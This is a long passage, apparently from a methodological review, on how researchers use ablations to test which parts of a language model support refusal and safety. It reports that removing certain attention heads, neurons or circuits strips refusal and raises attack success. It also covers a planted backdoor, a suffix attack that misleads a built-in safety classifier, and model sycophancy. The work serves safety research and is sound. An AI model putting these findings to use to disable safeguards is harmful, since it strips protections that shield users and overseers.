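Optimal ablation searches for the constant with the smallest effect, so a large effect is strong evidence that the component matters, but a small one is harder to interpret. Suppose the researcher fits the constant for the example neuron on harmful requests alone and counts each changed decision as a loss of 1. Fixing the neuron at 5 preserves every refusal, so its measured importance is zero, even though it controls refusal completely. On an even mix of harmful and harmless requests, any constant above 3.5 makes the model refuse everything, and any lower one makes it answer everything. Half the decisions are wrong either way, so the loss correctly shows that the neuron matters.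 But the refusal rate on harmful requests could be 100% or 0%, depending on which of these equally good constants the search finds. The search can also choose a value outside the neuron's normal range, since 1,000 would preserve refusals just as well as 5.

### Projecting out a direction

Projecting a direction v out of an activation vector h, so that h′ = h − (h·v)v, shows what the model would do if its activations had no component along v. This is a form of zero ablation, since h′·v = 0 for every request, and it has the same weakness if zero is an unusual value for h·v. Adding back mv, where m is the average of h·v, turns it into mean ablation of the direction. Later layers may also write the direction again after the researcher removes it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied a direction linked to abandoning a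 correct answer when a user objects, and projected it out at three points in every layer so that later layers could not restore it.

Projection can also leave the information it was meant to remove. In an example from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), a network stores the same fact y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first coordinate. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. Whether the model's behaviour suffers depends on which copy its later layers read.

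Jiang then checked for this in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After projecting out a probe's direction, he trained a new probe on the altered activations, and it recovered the original accuracy in every case he checked. In one transformer, the new probe scored 1.000 even though the ablation had lowered the model's task accuracy by nearly a third. Jiang next removed one direction after another until no linear probe could beat chance. In two pretrained models, this lowered task accuracy by 71% and 89%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 3%.

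He concludes that ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity. That is correct if the claim is that the model needs the information, such as its knowledge that a request is harmful. The objection does not refute the narrower claim that refusal depends on this particular direction, because refusal drops even if other copies of the information remain. Removing many directions has its own problems. In Jiang's bracket task, random removals also began to do damage beyond about 32 directions out of 128. The procedure also erases only what a linear probe can read.

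### How far published results depend on the method

Miller and colleagues looked at claims that a particular circuit carries out a task. The usual test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's performance remains, which researchers call faithfulness. The original study of a well-known circuit for the Mary-and-John task reported that the circuit preserved 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues varied the test by using resampled values instead of means, ablating connections between components instead of whole components, and ablating every token position instead of selected ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others below 0%, meaning that the circuit preferred the wrong name. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging them, rather than calculating one percentage from the averages, also raised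 the score substantially.

These tests measure whether a circuit is sufficient, but the same choices affect tests of necessity. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that computes, at each position in a string, the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. The transformer was compiled from a known program, so researchers can check what every part does. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The connection looks unnecessary under resampling, which replaces this information with an identical copy, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it.

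Earlier researchers had tested three automated search methods on this model and concluded that all three missed part of the true circuit. They had defined the true circuit by zero ablation, while the searches used or approximated resampling. Miller and colleagues defined it by resampling as well, found that all three searches recovered it perfectly, and concluded that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". The same could happen with refusal. A component that supplies something every answer needs would count as necessary for refusal under zero ablation but not under resampling.

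Later researchers have responded in several ways. *MIB* is a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, and *MIB* (2025) includes optimal ablation among its methods, with a separate constant for each part of the network. Its developers keep the constant that gives the lowest loss on examples they did not use to fit it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes the method part of the claim itself. He defines the quantity under study as

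θ = E[Y(X, I)]

where Y is the score, X is an input from a stated set and I is an intervention from a stated set. Changing the replacement value changes θ, so a positive result under zero ablation and a null under mean ablation are answers about two different quantities. This makes results easier to compare, but researchers still have to argue for the quantity that matters for safety.

Other studies repeat their experiments with a second method, and the results sometimes agree well. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested circuits for six tasks with zero ablation and found that their conclusions held under mean ablation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics problems reduced performance on those problems by 40.6% with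 zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Performance on a general measure fell by 1.0% with both. The dependence on method that Miller and colleagues found is therefore not universal, though neither check involved refusal.

### Should two methods have to agree?

Mechanistic Validity requires at least two methods because each has different weaknesses. If refusal falls under zero ablation, the cause may be an unnatural activation. That explanation becomes much less likely if refusal falls as much when the component's activation is replaced with its value from another real request. The website treats agreement between zero, mean and resample ablation as the gold standard, and it counts necessity as only partly shown when researchers report one method. By that standard, *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) would need to supplement the zero ablations it uses to tie refusal to small circuits.

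Agreement between ablation methods is weaker evidence when the methods share a weakness. Zeroing a neuron and projecting out its axis are the same operation, so their results will always agree. All the methods can also leave later layers with an impossible combination of signals, such as one component indicating a harmless request while the others indicate a harmful one.

Disagreement between ablation methods does not show that a component is unnecessary. The neuron in the example controls refusal completely, yet it would fail a test that required both zero and mean ablation to lower the refusal rate on harmful requests. It would pass if the researcher instead measured the gap in refusal rates between harmful and harmless requests. When methods disagree, researchers should find out how each replacement changed the model's behavior before they rule out the component. They should also choose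 the methods in advance, because trying five and reporting only the two that agree provides very little evidence.

### The empty ablation

Before removing anything, researchers can run the ablation code with no component selected. The output should match the original model's exactly. If it doesn't, the code itself is changing the model's behaviour, and part of any measured effect will come from the code. Li and Subramani build this requirement into their definition of ablation, under which removing the empty set of components leaves the model unchanged.

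Aamir and Bin Adil found that two software engines running the same model often produced different answers, even though both always chose the most probable next word. They were looking for a small effect (the ablation turned out to lower the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers by 4.8 percentage points), so they generated both the intact and the ablated answers with the same engine. Lowering the numerical precision also changed about one label in ten. Comparing an intact model at one precision with an ablated model at another could therefore show an apparent effect even if the ablation had none.

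Rounding can leave tiny discrepancies. Kousar and Zia ran their full procedure without an ablation and obtained identical predictions but a KL divergence of 8.0 × 10⁻⁷. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero when they are the same.

The empty-ablation check can't show that the code removes the right component. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that was supposed to zero single attention heads in GPT-2 small. It zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed the heads together, so it removed a mixture of all of them. The effects it measured for each head were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. With no head selected, this program would have changed nothing and passed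 the check. Huang's tests therefore also confirm that the corrected code zeroes the chosen head's values, leaves every other head's values unchanged, and restores the exact original output when the researcher switches the ablation off.

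## What have ablations in language models found, and how did they rule out general damage?

Researchers have made language models stop refusing harmful requests by ablating a tiny fraction of their parts, in one case a single attention head. This alone does not show that those parts support safety, because a model too damaged to write a coherent sentence also stops refusing. How convincing each finding is therefore depends on how well the study ruled out general damage.

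### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues traced refusal to a single direction in the residual stream. Projecting out this direction removes the behaviour, according to the summary in *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026). That paper also cites later studies that disagree about how concentrated refusal is. One found several directions that work independently, and another found a single MLP neuron that was sufficient.

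Projecting out a random direction and checking that refusal survives is an obvious control, but an easy one to pass. For an activation vector h with d entries and a random direction v of length one, the average of (h·v)² is |h|²/d. If d is 4,096, a random direction accounts for about 0.02% of the vector's squared length on average, so removing it changes almost nothing. The refusal direction is a difference between two average activations and probably accounts for much more. A harder control would remove a direction that accounts for just as much but is unrelated to refusal, such as the difference between the average activations on prompts about cooking and prompts about sport.

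### Safety heads

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, searched for attention heads that support refusal. Their main model, Llama-2-7b-chat, has 1,024 heads. They estimated that ablating each head and generating full answers would take about 850 hours on one processor, so they ranked the heads with a cheaper score:

Ships(q, h) = D_KL( p(q; θ) ‖ p(q; θ∖h) )

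Here q is a harmful request, p(q; θ) is the intact model's output distribution, p(q; θ∖h) is the distribution with head h ablated, and D_KL is the KL divergence between them.

The score measures how far the output moves but not in which direction. Suppose the intact model starts its answer with "I" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time, and an ablation swaps the two percentages. The score is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76, although the model refuses either way. If the second word were "Sure" instead of "Sorry", the score would be the same, but the model would now mostly comply. Zhou and colleagues assumed that when an aligned model departs from its usual refusals, it is probably moving towards compliance. They tested this by generating 128 tokens per request from the ablated model and measuring the attack success rate.

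For each request, they ablated the head with the highest score. In Llama-2-7b-chat, this raised the average attack success rate over three sets of harmful requests from 0.04 to 0.64, the source of the often-quoted claim that ablating one head makes the model answer 16 times as many harmful queries. In Vicuna-7b-v1.5, a related model, the rate rose from 0.27 to 0.55.

The ablated head could differ from one request to the next, and picking the best of 1,024 heads for every request favours large effects. Zhou and colleagues then chose heads for a whole set of requests at once. They found the main directions in which the final-layer activations varied across the set, and scored each head by how far ablating it rotated those directions. Ablating the top head raised the attack success rate by 0.63 on one set and 0.58 on another, compared with 0.66 and 0.62 when they chose a head for each request.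 Choosing a separate head for each request therefore explains little of the effect.

They also ablated all 1,024 heads one at a time and found that most of these ablations made a negligible difference. This is better than comparing the chosen head with a few random ones because it covers every other head in the model. It rules out the possibility that losing any head would have had the same effect.

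It is less clear that the model needs what these heads write. Zhou and colleagues ablated heads by either flattening their attention, so that each head weighted all earlier tokens equally, or shrinking their output almost to zero. When they chose heads over a whole set of requests, flattening one to five heads raised the attack success rate by an average of 0.68 and 0.63 on the two sets, while shrinking raised it by 0.02 and 0.00. They conclude that the heads matter because they extract information from the request. But a head that writes almost nothing can't pass on that information either, so shrinking should have weakened refusal too. Another explanation is that a flattened head feeds later layers a misleading signal, the damage that Li and Janson call spoofing, and that the model copes better with a missing signal than a misleading one. The two methods are hard to compare because they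 mostly ranked different heads at the top. When Zhou and colleagues chose heads separately for each request, shrinking did raise the success rate, by an average of 0.22 and 0.30.

Another of their experiments suggests that safety training did not give the heads their role. They replaced all the attention weights in the aligned model with those of the base model (the version before safety training), and the aligned model stayed nearly as safe. Refusal can therefore depend on a head that safety training did not need to change.

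### A logit gap is not a refusal

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for smaller components in Qwen3-4B, a model with 350,208 MLP neurons. Before a language model picks a token, it gives every possible token a score called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely. Liu and colleagues measured the logit gap at the start of the answer:

F = (average logit of refusal tokens) − (average logit of compliance tokens)

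Refusal tokens are words such as "Sorry", and compliance tokens are words such as "Sure". A positive gap predicts refusal. To rank neurons, the researchers took the difference between each neuron's activation on a harmful prompt and its activation on an altered copy, then multiplied it by how strongly the neuron's output changes the gap. They then zeroed the 50 highest-ranked neurons and two sets of randomly chosen neurons.

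| Neurons zeroed | Change in logit gap |
|---|---|
| 50 highest-ranked | −64% |
| 50 random, same layers | +0.2% |
| 50 random, early layers | −0.7% |

These results come from the same 16 prompts used to find the neurons. On 200 new prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the gap fell by 56.6%, with a 95% interval from 52.8% to 60.4%. Copying the 50 neurons' activations from harmful prompts into six harmless ones also made the model refuse all six. These neurons control the gap, unlike randomly chosen ones.

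However, a smaller logit gap does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. For example, a gap of 10 that falls by 64% is still 3.6, so refusal tokens still outscore compliance tokens on average. Liu and colleagues had checked that the sign of the gap correctly predicted between 94% and 100% of the models' responses to harmful prompts, so a gap that shrinks without changing sign gives no reason to expect compliance.

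Despite the 64% figure, the ablated model gave harmful help on only 3 of 520 harmful prompts, and all 3 answers included disclaimers. The ablation changed 296 answers from a stock refusal to a warning that the request was illegal or unethical, and another 96 to hedged replies that were hard to classify. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control which form of refusal the model uses, rather than whether it refuses. Checking only for stock refusal phrases would have made the model appear much less safe after the ablation.

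A smaller test in the same paper seems to contradict this. It lists 12 of 14 refused prompts (86%) as switching to compliance after the same ablation, compared with less than 1% by the other count. The answers in the smaller test were only 60 tokens long, and it may count warnings that engage with the topic as compliance.

Liu and colleagues generated no text with random neurons ablated, reasoning that a shift of under 1% in the gap was too small to change behaviour. That is probably true of the first word the model writes. But in the 14-prompt test, the average gap fell by only 49%, which would not reverse its sign, and they still counted 12 flips. The gap is evidently a poor predictor of what this ablated model writes, so they should have generated text for the random ablations too.

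The finding also does not hold for every model. Similar ablations reduced the gap by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and had no effect in Gemma-2-9B.

### What should a random ablation match?

A matched random ablation removes randomly chosen components of the same kind and number as the ones under study. It tests whether removing any such set would have the same effect, but the result depends on how "the same kind" is defined.

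Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, used transcoders, which are separate networks that re-express an MLP's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They estimated how much each feature contributed to refusal on 1,429 harmful prompts, and from this identified a safety circuit containing between 1.2% and 1.8% of the features. They then tested the circuit on 520 prompts from a different collection. In a small Llama 3.2 model, setting the circuit's features to zero lowered the refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, and multiplying them by ten raised it to 99.4%. When they scaled the same number of random features, the refusal rate stayed within 8 points of its average and showed no trend.

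This control matches the number of features but probably not how active they are. Most transcoder features are already zero on any given prompt, so setting them to zero changes nothing. The safety features were included in the circuit partly because they were active on harmful prompts. A fairer control would randomly choose features that are equally active on the same prompts. The 47-point drop is large enough that this control might well confirm the safety features' role, but the current experiment can't show whether the drop came from removing safety features specifically or from removing a lot of activity.

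The layer also matters. Eswar and colleagues audited seven methods for ranking a model's rows of weights by importance. Each row produces one number in a layer's output. For each method, they zeroed the 30% of rows ranked least important and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between. If the ranking is good, perplexity should stay low.

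| Ranking method, Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity with the method's own rows zeroed | Perplexity with random rows zeroed, same number per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 97.8 | 1,301 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 830.4 | 459 |

Both methods estimate a row's importance by tracing the output back through the network. With integrated gradients, zeroing the chosen rows did far less damage than zeroing random rows in the same layers, so the method had found dispensable rows. With relevance propagation, zeroing the chosen rows did more damage than zeroing the random ones, so any advantage over a completely random choice in this half of the test came from picking the right layers. Relevance propagation did better in the other half, where zeroing the rows it ranked most important raised perplexity to 8.3 million. Its weakness in the first half is easy to miss because Eswar and colleagues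 compare both controls with a ranking that combines the two methods, which scored 66.1.

The audit also found that a ranking can be reproducible but wrong. Ranking rows by their average activation gave almost the same order from 8 samples of text as from 128, with a rank correlation of 0.994. Yet zeroing the rows ranked least important raised perplexity to 139,874. Finding the same "safety components" twice is therefore weak evidence that they have any effect.

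### Subtracting the control

The random ablations in *SafeEvo* did considerable damage, so they are a useful test of how to interpret a control. Yu and colleagues zeroed a refusal circuit of fewer than 1% of the parameters in each of three models. Two of them, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, had received no safety training but already refused some harmful requests. The third was an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each weight matrix (a random mask). The final column below is the result for the circuit minus the result for the random mask.

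| Model | Measure | Intact | Circuit ablated | Random mask | Circuit minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal rate | 55.35% | 0.00% | 37.74% | −37.74 points |
| Llama-3-8B | Attack success rate | 48.43% | 91.19% | 49.06% | +42.13 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Refusal rate | 61.01% | 0.63% | 22.64% | −22.01 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Attack success rate | 32.70% | 88.68% | 64.15% | +24.53 points |
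| Mistral-7B | Refusal rate | 35.85% | 0.63% | 42.14% | −41.51 points |
| Mistral-7B | Attack success rate | 42.14% | 88.05% | 35.22% | +52.83 points |

In Llama-3-8B, ablating the circuit lowered the refusal rate by 55.35 points, 37.74 more than the 17.61-point drop from the random mask. The percentages correspond to 159 prompts, so the random mask removed 28 refusals but added only one harmful answer. Most of the lost refusals must have been replaced by responses that were neither refusals nor harmful answers, as one would expect from general damage. The attack success rate therefore distinguishes the circuit from the random mask more clearly than the refusal rate does.

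The two rates for the intact Llama model add up to more than 100%, so the judges must have labelled at least six answers as both refused and harmful. This may be because the refusal judge read only the first 150 characters, so an answer that opened with a refusal and then helped could count as both.

The Qwen-2.5-7B results show why the control matters. Ablating the circuit raised the attack success rate by 55.98 points, the figure Yu and colleagues give in their introduction. But the random mask, which removes arbitrary neurons, raised it by 31.45 points, from 32.70% to 64.15%, more than half as much. They describe the increases under random ablation as much smaller, which is true of the other two models but overstated for this one.

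In Mistral-7B, the random mask raised the refusal rate by 6.29 points, so subtracting its effect makes the circuit's effect larger than the raw drop. This is odd for a control meant to measure background damage, but the increase amounts to ten prompts and may be chance.

Subtraction also assumes that general damage changes the refusal rate by the same amount in both ablations. Eswar and colleagues make a similar assumption when they argue that any shock common to two ablations cancels out of the difference. But the circuit ablation had already reduced Llama-3-8B's refusal rate to zero, so any general damage it also did could not lower the rate further. The difference of 37.74 points is best read as a rough indication of how much more the circuit matters than the random neurons, rather than as the exact share of refusal that the circuit produces.

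### Why one random draw is not enough

Yu and colleagues drew one random mask for each model. They fixed the draw in advance, so they could not pick a convenient one, but a single draw does not show how much random masks vary. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the random mask left a refusal rate of 22.64%, compared with the circuit's 0.63%. If they had drawn 100 random masks and several had also brought the rate close to zero, the circuit's result would not stand out.

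With N random masks, of which k lower refusal at least as much as the circuit does, a simple p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (1 + N)

The p-value is the chance that the circuit would rank this high if it were just another random mask. With one random mask, p can't be lower than 1/2, however large the difference. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random masks, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99.

Testing more prompts would not solve the problem. Using 16,000 prompts instead of 159 would measure the difference between this random mask and the circuit very precisely, but it would not show how other random masks behave. The random mask's effects on the refusal rate in the three models (−17.61, −38.37 and +6.29 points) don't provide a distribution either, because they come from different networks. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of vision-language models by comparing each candidate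 neuron with 300 controls.

In a later experiment with more random runs, Yu and colleagues trained models to be safer by updating only the circuit's neurons or the same number of random ones. In Llama-3-8B, the worst of their four circuit runs had an attack success rate of 8.81%, and the best of 18 random runs had 11.32%. The two groups did not overlap, which is much more informative than a single comparison. Repeating the ablation with many masks would take less compute, because it requires no training.

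### Choosing a circuit by its effect

The circuit in *SafeEvo* also differs from a random mask in how it was chosen. Yu and colleagues found it with an optimisation that favoured neurons that produce refusals by themselves and whose removal makes the rest of the model give harmful answers. The second criterion is almost the same as the result of the ablation. The random mask was chosen without a search, so part of the difference between their effects comes from the search itself.

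The researchers searched for the circuit using 100 prompts from one collection and measured the effect of removing it on prompts from another, so the effect was not limited to the prompts used in the search. This shows that removing a small set of neurons can make the model comply with harmful requests in general, but not that those neurons normally produce its refusals. With so many neurons to choose from, a search might find a small set whose removal pushes the model towards almost any kind of answer.

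A suitable control would run the same search with a different goal, such as finding neurons whose removal makes the model answer harmful requests with a weather report. If the search found an equally small set, the small size of the refusal circuit would be weak evidence about how the model refuses. A failed search would make the case for a real refusal mechanism much stronger.

### Can the ablated model still do anything else?

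*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar optimisation to find a safety circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, made up of 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons. Removing the circuit raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 96.9%, and from 7.9% to 81.5% on a separate benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. As a capability check, *SafeSeek* then gave the ablated model three standard tests unrelated to safety.

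| Test | Score after ablation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.6% | −2.9 points |
| Academic and professional knowledge (MMLU) | 64.2% | −5.5 points |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 52.9% | −1.8 points |

The ablated model still solved two thirds of the mathematics problems, which a badly damaged model could not do, so general damage is an unlikely explanation for the 96-point rise. The 5.5-point drop on knowledge questions is harder to interpret. Removing random heads and neurons might lower the score as much, or the safety circuit might also help the model answer those questions. Running the same three tests after a matched random ablation would help distinguish these explanations.

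The same paper includes a clear case of general damage that looked like a successful ablation. The researchers had planted a backdoor in the model, a secret phrase that made it misbehave, and they searched for the components responsible. Removing the circuit found by their full method lowered the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0.0% and left the mathematics score at 72.0%. Leaving out one step of the optimisation also lowered the success rate to 0.0%, but only because the whole model had stopped working. It solved none of the mathematics problems and scored 25.9% on the knowledge test, about what guessing would achieve with four options.

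General damage lowers both the refusal rate, which makes the ablated component look important for safety, and the attack success rate, which makes it look unimportant. When Zhou and colleagues ablated groups of heads, the attack success rate rose until they had removed about three heads, then tended to fall as the model produced nonsense, which they counted as failed attacks. A drop in refusals together with a rise in attack success is therefore much better evidence that a component matters for safety than either change alone.

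Tests of sufficiency have the same problem. Yu and colleagues also ran the *SafeSeek* circuit with everything outside it switched off, and took the resulting attack success rate of 0.0% as evidence that the circuit enforces safety on its own. But a network with that much switched off could also score 0.0% by producing gibberish. In *SafeEvo*, Yu and colleagues used the refusal rate for the same kind of test and got 100% in all three models. That result rules out gibberish, but the networks could still be refusing every prompt, harmless ones included.

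A capability check can miss damage if the tests are too easy. Zhou and colleagues found little loss on five standard tests of reading, reasoning and general knowledge, but those tests mostly require the model to pick between a few short options. A model might do well on them and still become incoherent in a long answer. Reading the model's answers can help detect this kind of damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, Liu and colleagues found that zeroing 1,000 neurons turned all 12 refused prompts into compliance, but about half the answers were degraded. They do not treat this as a clean, targeted ablation.

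### Control tasks and double dissociation

General tests show whether the model still works, but not exactly what the ablated component did. To find that out, researchers need a control task that resembles the safety behaviour but doesn't involve safety. For example, a chatbot should decline to read out a user's calendar if it has no access to it. If ablating a component stops the chatbot from declining this request as well as harmful ones, the component probably supports declining in general.

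In *Perturbation Probing*, a second task changed the interpretation of an experiment on sycophancy. When Liu and colleagues zeroed 20 neurons in Qwen3.5-2B, the share of questions on which the model gave in to a user's objections fell from 36.7% to 0%, which suggested that the neurons were a source of sycophancy. The model also became worse at correcting a user's false claim in a single exchange. The researchers concluded that the neurons make the model second-guess what it has been told, which helps it correct users' mistakes but also leads it to abandon correct answers when users object.

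Liu and colleagues also ran a control on the search itself, because a ranking always has a top 50, whether or not those neurons matter. They applied the same procedure to eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B and ablated the top 50 neurons for each. Ablation weakened the model's tendency towards refusal by 64% and towards sycophancy by 80%, but had no effect on the other six behaviours, which included recalling facts and choosing a language. The large effect on refusal was therefore not an automatic result of picking the highest-scoring neurons.

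Even if an ablation harms refusal and spares a good control task, such as mathematics, refusal may simply be easier to disrupt. If any damage of a certain size lowered a model's refusal by 30 points and its mathematics by 3, every ablation of that size would seem specific to safety. Masking random neurons in *SafeEvo* lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's refusal by 38 points, which suggests that this is a real possibility, though that model had no safety training to make its refusals robust.

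Neuroscientists deal with this problem by looking for a double dissociation, in which one lesion harms the first ability and spares the second, and another does the reverse. If refusal were merely more fragile than mathematics, no ablation could harm mathematics and leave refusal intact.

Published results come close to providing both halves. For the first, removing the *SafeSeek* circuit nearly eliminated safe behaviour and lowered mathematics scores by 2.9 points. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* supplies part of the second. It located five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and removing them lowered mathematics scores far more than scores on a general measure. The missing measurement is the refusal rate of a safety-trained model without its mathematics heads. If that rate stayed high, fragility could no longer explain why removing the safety circuit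 affects refusal so much more than mathematics.

### Ablations that increase refusal

Removing components can also make a model refuse more. Eswar and colleagues used pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to find rows of weights whose removal would favour refusal, and zeroed those rows in four instruction-tuned models. The models then refused almost all requests involving hate and crime, but still answered most harmless requests and wrote fluently. Zeroing the same number of random rows in each layer did not have this effect. Two ranking methods found largely different sets of rows, and zeroing either set increased refusal.

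General damage can't easily explain why a model would start refusing selectively while staying fluent. The most likely explanation is that the removed rows had been suppressing refusal. Eswar and colleagues claim only that removing these rows is sufficient to produce refusal and that the effect is specific to these rows. They don't claim that any component is necessary, and their experiment doesn't test for necessity.

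A similar effect appeared by accident in Qwen3-4B. After Liu and colleagues ablated the 50 neurons behind its stock refusals, 7 of 17 answers to prompts about suicide changed from unclear to a definite refusal. They suggest that the ablation removed neurons that soften the model's phrasing but left intact a partly separate set for prompts about suicide. An average over all harmful prompts would have hidden this, because the stock refusals lost elsewhere far outnumbered the seven refusals gained.

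## How are modules that were built in for safety tested?

Engineers who add a safety module to a system know where it is and what they meant it to do. This avoids one doubt about the experiments above, where researchers picked components partly for the size of their effect. They still have to test whether the finished system depends on the module and, if there are several, how much each contributes.

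### Flipping a safety bit

The Safe Transformer, which Feng and colleagues released in March 2026, has a single safety bit halfway up its layers. They first froze the original model and trained a classifier to set the bit, using 18,000 harmless prompts and 18,000 prompts that had led some model to give an unsafe answer. They then froze the classifier and used 9,000 pairs of helpful answers and refusals to train the rest of the module and the upper layers, so that the model would answer or refuse according to the bit.

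Because the stages are separate, researchers can set the bit by hand to test whether it controls the upper layers, then let the classifier set it to test the whole mechanism. These are the results on 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones.

| Setting | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no module | 42.0% | 94.8% |
| Bit forced to "safe" | 39.0% | 95.2% |
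| Bit forced to "unsafe" | 100% | 0.0% |
| Bit set by the classifier | 99.5% | 32.8% |

Forcing the bit to "unsafe" makes the model refuse everything, so the "unsafe" value is sufficient for refusal as well as necessary for much of it.

Flipping the bit by hand doesn't show whether the classifier recognises harm. Letting the classifier set the bit, instead of forcing it to "safe", raised refusal of harmful prompts by 60.5 points but also cut answers to harmless ones by 62.4. On this test, the module mostly made the model refuse more prompts of both kinds. However, the harmless prompts in this test were tricky ones. On new prompts similar to its training data, the classifier separated harmful from harmless almost perfectly.

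The experiment also doesn't show how much the bit helps against attacks. Across three sets of harmful questions and four ways of asking them, the average attack success rate was 24.1% for the original model and 2.2% for the Safe Transformer. (The abstract's range of 0 to 0.7% leaves out the hardest set.) Feng and colleagues ran these attacks only with the classifier setting the bit. Repeating them with the bit forced to "safe" would show how much of the improvement comes from the bit. On the hardest set, adding a suffix to the question succeeded 20.4% of the time against the Safe Transformer, compared with 5.8% against a model they had fine-tuned without the module. They think the suffix misleads the classifier, which would mean that the attacker can change the bit through the prompt.

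Flipping the bit to "safe" is also not the same as removing the module, since "safe" is itself a signal to help. Removing the whole module would leave the upper layers without an input they were trained to use. The module affects the model even with the bit at "safe". In that setting, the model solved 24.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the original model solved 36.1%.

### Leave one out, add one, or test every combination

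When a system has several modules, researchers have to choose which combinations to run. For a system with two modules, let Y(a, b) be the average safety score, where a is 1 if module A is present and 0 if it is absent, and b is defined the same way for module B.

A leave-one-out design starts from the full system and removes each module in turn. Its estimate for A is Y(1,1) − Y(0,1). An add-one design starts from the bare system and adds modules in sequence. If A goes in first, its estimate is Y(1,0) − Y(0,0). A full factorial design runs all four combinations, which gives both differences. Their average is the main effect of A:

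Main effect of A = ½ [(Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)) + (Y(1,0) − Y(0,0))]

The interaction is the difference between them, though some textbooks halve it:

Interaction of A and B = (Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)) − (Y(1,0) − Y(0,0))

A negative interaction means the modules overlap, so each adds less when the other is present. In the earlier example of two detectors, the first adds 90 points alone and 18 alongside the second, so its main effect is 54 and the interaction is −72. A positive interaction means each module adds more when the other is present. If the interaction is zero, all three designs give the same answer.

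The main effect of module A averages its effect in systems with and without module B, so it doesn't measure whether A is necessary in the full system. Perhaps nobody would deploy the systems without B. The average can also hide a large effect. If A raises safety by 20 points when B is present and lowers it by 20 when B is absent, its main effect is zero, but removing A from the full system lowers safety by 20 points. Researchers who run a factorial design should therefore report the score for every combination as well as the averages.

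The drawback of a factorial design is that it needs 2^k runs for k modules, while the other two designs need k + 1. Three modules need eight runs instead of four, and ten need 1,024 instead of 11.

Removing all the modules together takes only two runs, but it doesn't show how much each one contributes. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) switched off three safety layers at once in an assistant that carries out tasks in business software: one hides actions that the user has no permission for, another checks the details of each action, and a third asks the user to confirm. Unsafe actions rose from 0 to 2 in 25 tasks. By the coin-toss calculation, two changes in the same direction give p = 0.5, so the count by itself is weak evidence. The software's own checks still caught most violations. Completed tasks fell from 23 to 17, partly because the model no longer received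 the detailed error messages that had helped it correct itself. Sohail and Haider left tests of single layers for later work.

### Why the order matters

*SafeMind* (2025) is a good example of an add-one design. It tests agents in which a language model, here GPT-4o, plans a robot's actions. The basic agent has a planner that writes a plan and an executor that turns the plan into actions. The researchers added three safety modules. The task module looks up safety rules relevant to the instruction, the plan module looks up rules relevant to the plan and the scene, and the action module checks the final actions and sends back corrections. The table gives the percentage of test cases that the agent handled without breaking a safety rule.

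| Agent | Dangerous instruction | Dangerous surroundings | Steps in a risky order | Explicit safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and executor | 18.6 | 37.2 | 54.5 | 77.6 |
| + task module | 42.4 | 56.1 | 72.6 | 77.8 |
| + plan module | 56.9 | 72.6 | 76.4 | 78.5 |
| + action module | 58.1 | 72.8 | 78.5 | 92.5 |

On dangerous instructions, such as pouring hot water near a dog, the task module added 23.8 points, the plan module 14.5 and the remaining module 1.2. *SafeMind* concludes that the task module gives the largest individual improvement, but that module was added first, when there was the most left to fix. The task and plan modules search the same collection of safety rules in the same way, and the paper describes their coverage as overlapping. Together they added 38.3 points. If the plan module could have added 30 points alone, adding it first would have credited it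 with 30 points and the task module with 8.3.

The first step measures the effect of the task module alone, while the last is a leave-one-out test that compares the full system with one that lacks only the action module. The action module's 1.2 points therefore mean that removing it from the full system makes little difference on dangerous instructions, but they don't show what it could do without the other modules. It might catch many of the same hazards, or very few if its checks depend on the rules that the other modules retrieve.

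The ranking is almost reversed for explicit requirements, such as an instruction to pour oil into a pan within two steps of switching on the stove. The first two modules added 0.2 and 0.7 points, and the action module added 14.0. The paper's plausible explanation is that general safety rules rarely contain time limits, whereas the action module can count the steps. Someone who tested only dangerous instructions would have discarded the module that matters most for time limits.

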